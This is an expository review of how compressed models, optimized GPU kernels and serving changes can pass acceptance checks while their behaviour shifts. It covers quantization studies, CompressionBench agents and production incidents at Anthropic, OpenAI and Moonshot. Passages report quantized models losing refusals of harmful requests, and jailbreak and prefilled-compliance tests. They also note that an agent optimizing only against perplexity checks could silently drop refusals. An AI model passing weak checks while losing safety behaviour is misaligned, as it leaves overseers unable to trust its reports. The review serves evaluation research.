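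The audit covered 716 candidate kernels from seven collections. It passed 172, failed 397 and left 147 unresolved. The researchers then ran six existing validators, taken from other kernel benchmarks and training systems, on the same candidates. Each validator rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%. The validator with the tightest tolerance, 0.00001, rejected the most. Tolerance wasn't the only cause, because the counts also include kernels that a validator couldn't evaluate.

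Of the kernels that each validator accepted and the audit could decide, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit. These figures don't estimate how often AI-written kernels are bad, for several reasons:

- The researchers chose the mix of collections. All 117 kernels from CUDA-L1 that KernelBench's check accepted failed the audit, compared with 15 of 49 from a set of production kernels. A different mix would give a different total.
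- Sixty candidates were controls that the researchers built to call a library openly.
- The percentages leave out unresolved cases.
- Most failures were for library calls, which the original prompts didn't always forbid.

The last reason matters most for behavior preservation, since a library call doesn't by itself change the results. In the two main collections, the audit found wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1% of the kernels each validator had accepted, but forbidden library calls in 51.9% to 67.5%.

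The audit may also be too strict. Human reviewers who didn't know its verdicts judged a sample of 120 candidates, allowing openly declared library calls. From their labels, Li and colleagues estimate that the audit rejects about 37% of the kernels that reviewers would consider clean, counting only kernels on which it reaches a verdict. It catches about 96% of those that reviewers would consider defective.

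### When a check can decline to answer

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used each validator to choose one of five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks, or none if no candidate passed. Coverage is the share of tasks with a chosen kernel. Human reviewers decided which of the chosen kernels were unsafe.

| Validator | Tolerance for 32-bit numbers | Coverage | Unsafe share of chosen kernels |
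|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 90.5% | 34.8% |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 78.9% | 35.0% |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 74.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 73.7% | 30.4% |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 72.0% | 29.9% |
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| KernelAudit | set for each output | 26.7% | 1.6–3.2% |

KernelAudit chose 62 kernels, of which 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had no human label. The last row gives a range because of the unlabeled kernel. The validator with the tightest tolerance had the highest share of unsafe kernels. Tightening the tolerance doesn't catch a forbidden library call that returns the right answer.

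When the goal is optimization, not selecting a kernel does relatively little harm, because the reference still works and the user loses only the speedup. Suppose each good kernel adds 1 to a validator's score and each unsafe one subtracts c. KernelGYM's check selected 210 kernels, 73 of them unsafe, so it scores 137 − 73c if all the others are good. KernelAudit scores about 60 − 2c if the unlabeled kernel is unsafe, so it is the better choice when c exceeds about 1.1. It also scores higher than CUDA-Agent, the most selective of the six validators, when c exceeds about 1.6.

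This calculation favors KernelAudit if library calls count as unsafe, but someone who considers them harmless would penalize many of the kernels it avoids much less. The benefit was also small in practice. Even when the researchers chose the fastest eligible candidate, only six of the 232 tasks got a kernel with a reliably measured speedup.

Most of the lost coverage came from missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 789 were unresolved and 187 failed. Much of the evidence came from earlier runs that lacked some of the current tests, so a complete audit might resolve more cases without loosening any requirement.

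### The cost in computing time

Stricter checks usually take longer. On 46 tasks, timestamps on saved results suggest that Li and colleagues' audit took a median of about 7.5 minutes, compared with 77 seconds for the weaker checks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of timestamps didn't cover exactly the same work.

For some operations, a program can check every result at run time with little extra computation. To check whether a matrix C equals the product of two n × n matrices A and B, Freivalds' algorithm picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing the product by the standard method takes n³. If r consists of random zeros and ones, each trial misses a wrong product at most half the time in exact arithmetic, so ten independent trials all miss it less than once in 1,000. Checks on real kernels must also tolerate rounding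 error, so a small enough mistake can still pass.

Veit found that ten trials on an NVIDIA H100 GPU added 185% to the time for multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, but only 0.48% for 32,768 × 32,768 matrices.

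## Does an unchanged average score mean an unchanged model?

A tolerance for a GPU kernel applies to every number the kernel returns. For a compressed language model, developers usually apply a tolerance to one average, such as accuracy on a benchmark. Defenders of this practice point out that compression barely changes the average. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang et al., 2026) cites several systematic evaluations in which storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Critics reply that many individual answers can change while the average stays the same. They also worry that the model gets worse mainly at things a standard benchmark barely covers, such as answering rare questions, using less common languages, handling long documents and refusing harmful requests.

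### Gains and losses that cancel

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) argues that a model can change even when its average score barely does. It tested models of the Llama 2 generation across six quantization methods and seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Models are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a small disturbance changes the wrong ones more easily. This helps explain why so many wrong answers become right, even though on a question with four options a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of making it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the top two options differed in probability by 0.76 on average when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One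 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original model gets 620 of 1,000 questions right, the compressed model gets 31 of those wrong. It also changes 50 wrong answers, and at one in three, about 17 of them become right. The score falls by 1.4 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Many flips may be close calls that the original model might also have decided differently. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights. With a common 8-bit method, just rearranging the questions in a batch could change answers. In six models, this changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization had. Flips aren't always harmless, though. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* also tested models on 80 two-turn conversations,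 and those with many flips wrote significantly worse replies than the originals.

Gains and losses can also cancel between categories, as researchers had found earlier in image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average:

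| Version | Average accuracy | Classes affected unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 119 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.60% | 637 |

The significance test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 it flagged for 16-bit numbers indicate almost no effect. Removing half the weights lowered the average score by only 0.8 points but affected 170 classes unevenly. The classes that did worse than average lost more than the others gained.

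At 90% pruning, the networks' most common label changed for about 10% of the test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of these images, mixed with others. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the rest. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the rest. Pruning therefore mostly changed the labels of hard images, some of which had no clear right answer.

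### Facts, languages and long documents

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressed language models lose knowledge unevenly. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with 11 methods and asked questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Even at mild settings, such as 4-bit quantization or removing 5% of the layers, 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The original Llama model had answered 26% of the questions correctly, so for that model the range is 6% to 9% of all questions, and newly correct answers offset part of this loss.

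Wu and colleagues mostly found that models lost more facts about better-known subjects than about obscure ones, whereas Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that rare facts would disappear first. After 5% of its layers were removed, a model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. With 4-bit quantization, the groups differed much less, and a second set of questions showed no consistent order. A team therefore can't assume that testing rare cases will reveal the worst losses.

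The models often remained confident in their new mistakes. After mild or moderate compression, their median confidence in answers that had become wrong was about 0.4 to 0.6. A system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person could miss many of these mistakes.

Quantization can also harm a model more in other languages than in English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized models with fewer than 4 billion weights to 3 bits, and their perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that when models had to find information in a long document, performance fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English. The losses also grew with document length, and at 128,000 tokens 4-bit quantization lowered performance by up to 23% on average.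 Benchmarks made of short English questions would miss both effects.

Some quantization methods use a sample text to decide which weights get more bits, so an English sample might favor English. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate harm to other languages. The quantization method may therefore matter as much as the language. Some small models also have too little ability in a language to measure a loss. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% on Hindi questions before compression, below the 10% expected from guessing.

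### Agents that recover from extra mistakes

A model that works as an agent can retry a failed step, so its final score is even less sensitive to changes in its behavior. Jang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by calling software tools. They ran six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Four models did both retail and phone-company tasks, and two did only phone-company tasks. Each of the ten combinations of model and task type had 114 tasks, with four attempts per task. Quantizing to 4 bits did not clearly change the final score in any combination.

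The largest hidden change was in Gemma-4-31B on the phone-company tasks. Jang and colleagues also ran the 4-bit model with a repair prompt, which asks the agent to diagnose each failed call and reminds it which tools it has:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Calls to tools the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
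| Failed calls per task | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| All tool calls per task | 7.29 | 9.43 | 6.20 |

Nearly all the wrong calls were to tools that only the customer could use, such as one that switches a phone to airplane mode. The original model had made the same mistake, and all but 3 of the 4-bit model's 1,646 wrong calls were to tools that the original had also wrongly called, so quantization seems to have changed decisions that were already close.

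The final score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a task, and the agent usually had enough attempts left to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores from the recorded runs with a limit of two, the difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. This is a projection, since nobody reran the agents under the stricter limit, but it matters for tasks in which a wrong action is hard to undo. The 4-bit model also made 29% more tool calls per task, which offsets some of the savings from quantization.

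These results also support part of the defenders' case. Wrong calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, and 8-bit quantization caused no significant damage in any. Qwen-3.6-27B almost never called a missing tool at 16 bits and was just as reliable at 4 bits. But even Gemma's flat score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equivalence test used a margin of 7.5 points. A team that could accept a loss of only 2 points would need to test on more tasks.

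Pruning seems riskier than quantization for models that use tools. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) reports that quantized models kept this ability better than pruned ones.

### Students that match the score but not the teacher

In distillation, the student is a separate network with its own weights, so a similar score is even weaker evidence of similar behavior. A student can be accurate and still have low fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's, including the wrong ones. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and the student 74. With these totals, the number of images that only one network got wrong could range from seven, if the student repeated all of the teacher's errors, to 141, if they shared none.

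In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues showed that low fidelity is common even when the student is large enough to copy the teacher exactly. They traced this largely to the difficulty of finding the right weights during training. They also found that a closer match didn't always make the student more accurate, so a team may accept low fidelity if it only wants the best possible student. To replace the teacher without unexpected changes in behavior, however, the team has to measure fidelity.

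A language model trained to imitate a teacher model can copy the teacher's style better than its ability. Every training answer shows the teacher's tone and layout, but a particular fact may appear in only one answer or in none. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller student models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters considered the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the students had come little or no closer to ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers covered poorly. A check that asks people which answer they prefer could therefore pass a student that knows much less than its teacher.

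Distillation can also weaken skills the student already had. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* reports that a version of Qwen2.5-7B did worse on agent tasks after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This result comes from one small model from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what current reasoning models lose. But it shows why a team should test a student on its intended work, even if the student has learned to reason more like its teacher.

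### Refusals of harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Ordinary benchmarks contain few requests of this kind, so a compressed model could lose this training without scoring lower. According to Abbas and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), an early study, covered eight aspects of trustworthiness and found moderate quantization mostly harmless.

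Later studies of small models found larger changes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the main quality score had fallen by no more than 2 points or had risen, but refusals had dropped by 12 to 68 points. Four examples show the pattern (AWQ and GPTQ are both 4-bit methods):

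| Compressed model | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score in the table measures how similar a model's text is to a reference answer, so it is not a strong test of ability. A rise of 8 points after compression is itself suspicious. A team that rejected any score change of more than 2 points in either direction would catch four of the nine cases. The other five would still pass, even though their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

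The results depended greatly on the quantization method. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were among the nine cases. None of the versions in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, changed refusals by more than 3 points at 5 to 8 bits or in the most common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. Another model judged which responses were refusals.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran a more controlled experiment on three models and registered the main tests in advance. In the first test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the second, the model received a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to trick it into complying, and wrote the whole reply. The table shows how the share of harmful or fulfilled replies changed at 4 bits, in percentage points:

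| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant start supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompt | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. Quantization made Qwen2.5-3B easier to push into a harmful reply and made Llama-3.2-3B more resistant to jailbreaks. But the Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it didn't get better at recognizing harm. The 6.2-point estimate for Qwen2.5-3B came from a model judge. Kaya also labeled replies without knowing which version wrote them, and got an estimate of 19.4 points with a wide margin of error.

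Kaya then tested whether any errors as large as the rounding errors would have had these effects. Random errors of that size moved the results in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and halving the errors reduced the Llama model's change from 10.3 to 5.8 points. The effects therefore came from the specific pattern of rounding errors, which differs between methods. The Q4_K_M format changed neither model's behavior. These differences between methods may explain why studies disagree so often, and they mean that a team can't predict a compressed model's refusals from its number of bits or its perplexity.

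A single changed reply is weak evidence of harm here too. Switching to an 8-bit version of each model changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, but the overall rate did not clearly change.

Pruning can also remove refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B lost 9% of its safety refusals when 10% of its weights were removed, and 14% when 20% were removed.

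Quantization can also bring back information that developers tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had unlearned. One likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. For example, if quantized weights can only take values 0.133 apart, one of which is 0.533, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.50 to 0.52 rounds to 0.533 either way.

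Most of these measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They are good evidence that quality scores can miss a loss of refusals, but they can't show how often this happens in the much larger models that companies serve.

### When the safety test is wrong

Some of the reported losses come from the tests. Abbas and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation:

measured change = true change + change in the test's error

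A test that makes the same errors before and after compression may understate a change in the model, but it can't show a change that didn't happen. A false change can appear when compression makes some kind of test error more common.

Many studies count refusals by searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't help". Abbas and colleagues first searched the opening 200 characters for 30 such phrases. They compared the results with human labels for 90 replies to harmful requests, including 20 they chose because the search was likely to fail on them. The search found only a third of all the refusals, and only 60% of those in the other 70 replies. It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the list didn't include, and others because the refusal began after a long introduction.

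A better phrase search showed that refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points across the eight models at 4 bits. Harmful compliance, corrected with the human labels, rose by only 2.6 points. A reply that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful, especially from a very small model. But the same search showed that refusals fell significantly in four of the eight models and rose significantly in none.

Results on truthfulness are more reassuring, though they also depend on the method. None of the eight models changed significantly at 4 bits on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one, three improved and three got worse. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the choice of scoring method even decided the direction:

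| How the test selects the model's answer | Change in accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Highest average probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Highest total probability of the answer text | +0.8 points |
| Highest probability of the answer's letter | −13.6 points |
| The same, averaged over both orders of the answers | −7.3 points |

Quantization had changed which answer position the model preferred, so part of the apparent loss came from the order of the answers. A team that reported only one row could reach a very different conclusion depending on which row it chose.

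Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups Bₖ with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|Bₖ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₖ) − confidence(Bₖ)|

where |Bₖ| is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error for that group is 20 points.

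Abbas and colleagues measured 80 changes in this error after quantization. Eleven were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and those eleven had no consistent direction. *XMerge* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B was overconfident after every layer-merging method tested, although a method that reconstructs the merged layers kept calibration closest to the original model's.

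Lower calibration error doesn't always mean a better model. Wu and colleagues found that calibration error fell most in models that compression had ruined. A model that is right 2% of the time and has 2% confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated but useless.

Averages can also hide changes in social bias. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, 3-bit quantization raised a model's preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, so the overall change was near zero. They also report a 53-point shift for the occupation "secretary", but that figure is less reliable because it is the most extreme result among many small groups and its confidence interval runs from 14 to 78 points.

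Studies disagree about how compression affects models' answers to ambiguous questions, where the right response is to say that the text doesn't give the answer. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that compressed models lose the ability to do this and fall back on stereotypes. Abbas and colleagues found that only two of their eight models changed significantly, one for the better and one for the worse.

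### Restoring what compression removed

Some losses are easy to repair once a team has found them. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's 4-bit version with the repair prompt completed more tasks than the 16-bit original without the prompt. The prompt did not significantly help the other models, and some scores fell slightly, so it works best on a fault that someone has already measured.

Thomas added a small set of corrections for each language to the 3-bit models. Each set adds 0.12% to the number of weights and takes less than 20 minutes to train on one GPU. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity. On a multilingual knowledge test, they recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy. A team that checked only perplexity would greatly overestimate how much ability the corrections restored.

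Other methods aim at safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a way to patch a model after quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* criticizes this approach for needing extra training data and working with only some kinds of quantization. It proposes that the quantization method optimize for safe behavior as well as low numerical error.

*Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to restore refusals that a model lost when a developer trained it further for a special task. The process takes 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer GPU. The compressed model refuses more than the version it replaces, which is also a change in behavior, even if most developers would want it.

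### When agents compress the models

Agents now choose and carry out the compression, so their acceptance checks determine which losses anyone notices. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), an agent decides which layers to prune and restores an earlier version when a step does too much damage, which happened in about 10% of its attempts. The agent's models scored 56% higher on a general-knowledge test than models from standard structured pruning. The agent chose better than a fixed procedure, but this comparison doesn't show how close its models are to the original. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes an agent with more freedom, which writes its own code to analyze and edit a small model's weights but can run only a limited number of evaluations.

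The most detailed evidence comes from CompressionBench, where six agents each compressed three models to two sizes. Zhong and colleagues report that the best model for each task averaged 77.3% on the three accuracy benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for the originals. Of the seven models that failed, six lost too much accuracy and one ran out of time while generating answers.

During the search, the agents received a score based on perplexity, which didn't reflect some large changes. Claude Opus 5.5 improved the perplexity of one compressed model over several versions, but the model's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 88% to 72%, while its programming and trivia scores rose. The agent had tested the model's written answers earlier but didn't repeat that test on the last versions. Three successive versions of a model compressed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 had nearly identical perplexity but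 answered 111, 104 and 115 of the 150 questions correctly.

Tests of whole answers revealed more. Two agents found that removing parts of a model had badly hurt its reasoning, but kept the pruned versions because they couldn't find a better design within the storage limit. While compressing a different model, one of these agents ran it in two ways and got different probabilities. This exposed a bug in the code that selects parts of the network, and fixing it cut the perplexity increase from about 11% to 4.5%.

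The final check covered storage, average accuracy on the three benchmarks and signs of cheating, but not speed. All 29 accepted models generated text more slowly than the originals when serving one request at a time, most at less than half the speed. Two of the three originals ran on two GPUs, while the compressed models ran on one. But the third original also ran on one GPU and was still about twice as fast as its fastest compressed version.

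The perplexity test used passages of about 2,000 tokens, far shorter than the documents on which 4-bit models did worst. None of the acceptance tests measured refusals or calibration, so an agent working to pass them would have no reason to preserve either. A model that had stopped refusing harmful requests could still pass.

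## Why checks before release missed degraded live models

CompressionBench evaluated each compressed model before anyone had used it. Companies that serve models to the public also evaluate changes before release, but in several cases users noticed worse answers that the evaluations had missed. People disagree about whether better tests before release would be enough. Some faults seem to appear only in use, because they depend on how busy the servers are or on what a user did an hour earlier.

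None of the companies involved attributes its faulty changes to an AI agent. Engineers apparently made the 2025 changes at Anthropic, and the company didn't specify in its 2026 account whether people or agents wrote the code. These cases therefore show how checks can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents' optimizations cause failures.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced this to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model:

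| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Very unlikely tokens got a high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| The same | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| The most likely token could disappear | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 to September 4 | Not published |
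| The same | Probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Until September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. About 30% of the people who used the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Customers who used Claude through Amazon were much less affected. At the peak, 0.18% of their Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected, but the repair didn't fully reach them until September 18.

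An average over all requests would hide a fault like this. Suppose a misdirected request is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall success rate falls by 0.08 points. An evaluation with 10,000 tasks and a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so it can't detect the loss. A test that sent 1,000 tasks to the wrong servers would easily detect the 10-point difference, but the team would first have to suspect those servers.

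The second fault came from an optimization meant to make the model run faster on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A configuration mistake made the model give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. For the two Opus models, this is probably the 56.5-hour episode that Willison (2025) reports in *Anthropic status*.

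### How a fast approximation lost the best token

The third fault affected how Claude picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 99% or 99.9%, and discards the rest. Ranking the tokens for this step is slow because Anthropic splits each model, and therefore the probabilities, across dozens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones.

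Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the threshold is 99%. If the approximation loses the fourth token, nothing changes, because the software would have discarded it anyway. But if it loses the first, the software chooses among the other three with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and can't pick the token it should have picked nine times out of ten.

Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model calculates probabilities in a 16-bit format, but Google's compiler converts some operations to 32 bits because the chips run them faster that way. If two tokens have probabilities of 40.10% and 40.05%, a 32-bit operation ranks the first one higher. Both round to 40.04% in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit operation may choose the second. When two steps disagreed about which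 token was most probable, the software could drop that token, so Anthropic added a workaround.

In August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate operation itself, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

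The fault was hard to reproduce. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran before or after the ranking operation and even on whether debugging tools were on. Ranking numbers has a known correct answer, so a differential test could have compared the fast operation with an exact one. But the short program Anthropic wrote to demonstrate the fault gave correct results on a CPU. A useful test would have had to run on a TPU, at many batch sizes, with the same surrounding code as the live service.

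During the investigation, the engineers found that exact ranking was no longer much slower than the approximation. They switched to exact ranking and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the evaluations and canaries missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a small canary group. The benchmarks missed the loss of quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as the agents on τ²-bench did after calling the wrong tools. A canary release doesn't help much either if the team judges Claude's answers with the same insensitive measurements.

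Users noticed the degradation, but each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so their reports seemed to describe random variation. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to how requests were distributed, because such changes were routine.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. That test should catch a repeat of the second fault, but it wouldn't catch a fluent answer that is slightly worse.

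### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another three overlapping problems. This time the model servers were working normally, and the faults were in the software around the model. Each began as an attempt to reduce delay, cost or the length of answers:

| Change | Purpose | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
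| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Remove old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster restarts | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Limit the length of answers | Fewer output tokens | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the exchange worthwhile, but users disagreed. It displayed notices explaining how to restore the higher setting, but most users kept the default, so it eventually changed the default back. More testing would not have settled the disagreement, which was about how much quality to give up for speed.

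The second change was an optimization with a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The service also caches the processed conversation so that the next request takes less processing. The cached copy expires when the user is away for long enough, so after an hour without activity the service would have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to remove the old reasoning once, at that point, to reduce the amount of text to process.

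Instead, on every later turn, the software removed all the reasoning except the most recent block. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, the software removed even the reasoning from that task. The removals also meant that the cached copy no longer matched the conversation, so more requests needed full processing. This made some sessions more expensive, although the optimization was meant to save money. Anthropic believes the extra processing is why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

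The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A fairly simple test could have exposed the bug without live traffic, if someone had thought of it. The test would leave a session idle for an hour (or move the clock forward), send three messages, and check that the reasoning from the first is still there for the third.

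Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant repositories, the newer model Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered one known bug, so it is weak evidence of how many such bugs the newer model would find in ordinary work.

For the third change, Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. In this case, a better check before release would probably have caught the problem.

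Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever these instructions change. It will also have more employees use the exact version that customers get. If a change might reduce intelligence, Anthropic will wait for a set period and then release it gradually.

### Shortened conversations in Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller causes rather than a single large one. One was compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can read at once, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the conversation and starts again from the summary.

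Codex compacts long sessions by summarizing them, and each summary can omit a detail that matters later. Evaluations confirmed that Codex did worse the more often a session was compacted, and a growing share of sessions were. An evaluation made of short tasks would never trigger compaction. OpenAI changed the process to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

The amount of text a service allows therefore affects quality as well as cost. According to Vaughan (2026), OpenAI reduced the usable limit for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 353,400 tokens to 258,400 on July 13, 2026. If summaries take up almost no space, a session that produces a million tokens would be compacted twice under the old limit and three times under the new one. The earlier evaluations give reason to expect that such sessions would lose some quality, but they used a different model and can't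 show how much.

### The same weights from different providers

When a company publishes a model's weights, many providers can run the model, each with its own software and optimizations. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and users complained that the models called tools less reliably on some services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

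It uses two measures. The first shows whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If T is the number of requests on which both do, P the number on which the provider's model does, and M the number on which Moonshot's does, the score is

F1 = 2T / (P + M)

The second measure is the share of the provider's tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 15, 2025:

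| Service | F1 | Tool calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when the company tested it repeatedly, because the model samples its answers. The company therefore treats 80% as acceptable. Nebius's score is far below what normal variation would produce. The formula implies that its model called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests on which Moonshot's did.

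A provider can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Groq's tool calls all had the right format, but it often called tools on different requests than Moonshot did. Together called tools on similar requests to Moonshot, but more than a quarter of its calls had the wrong format. A provider that checked only one of these measures could miss a serious fault.

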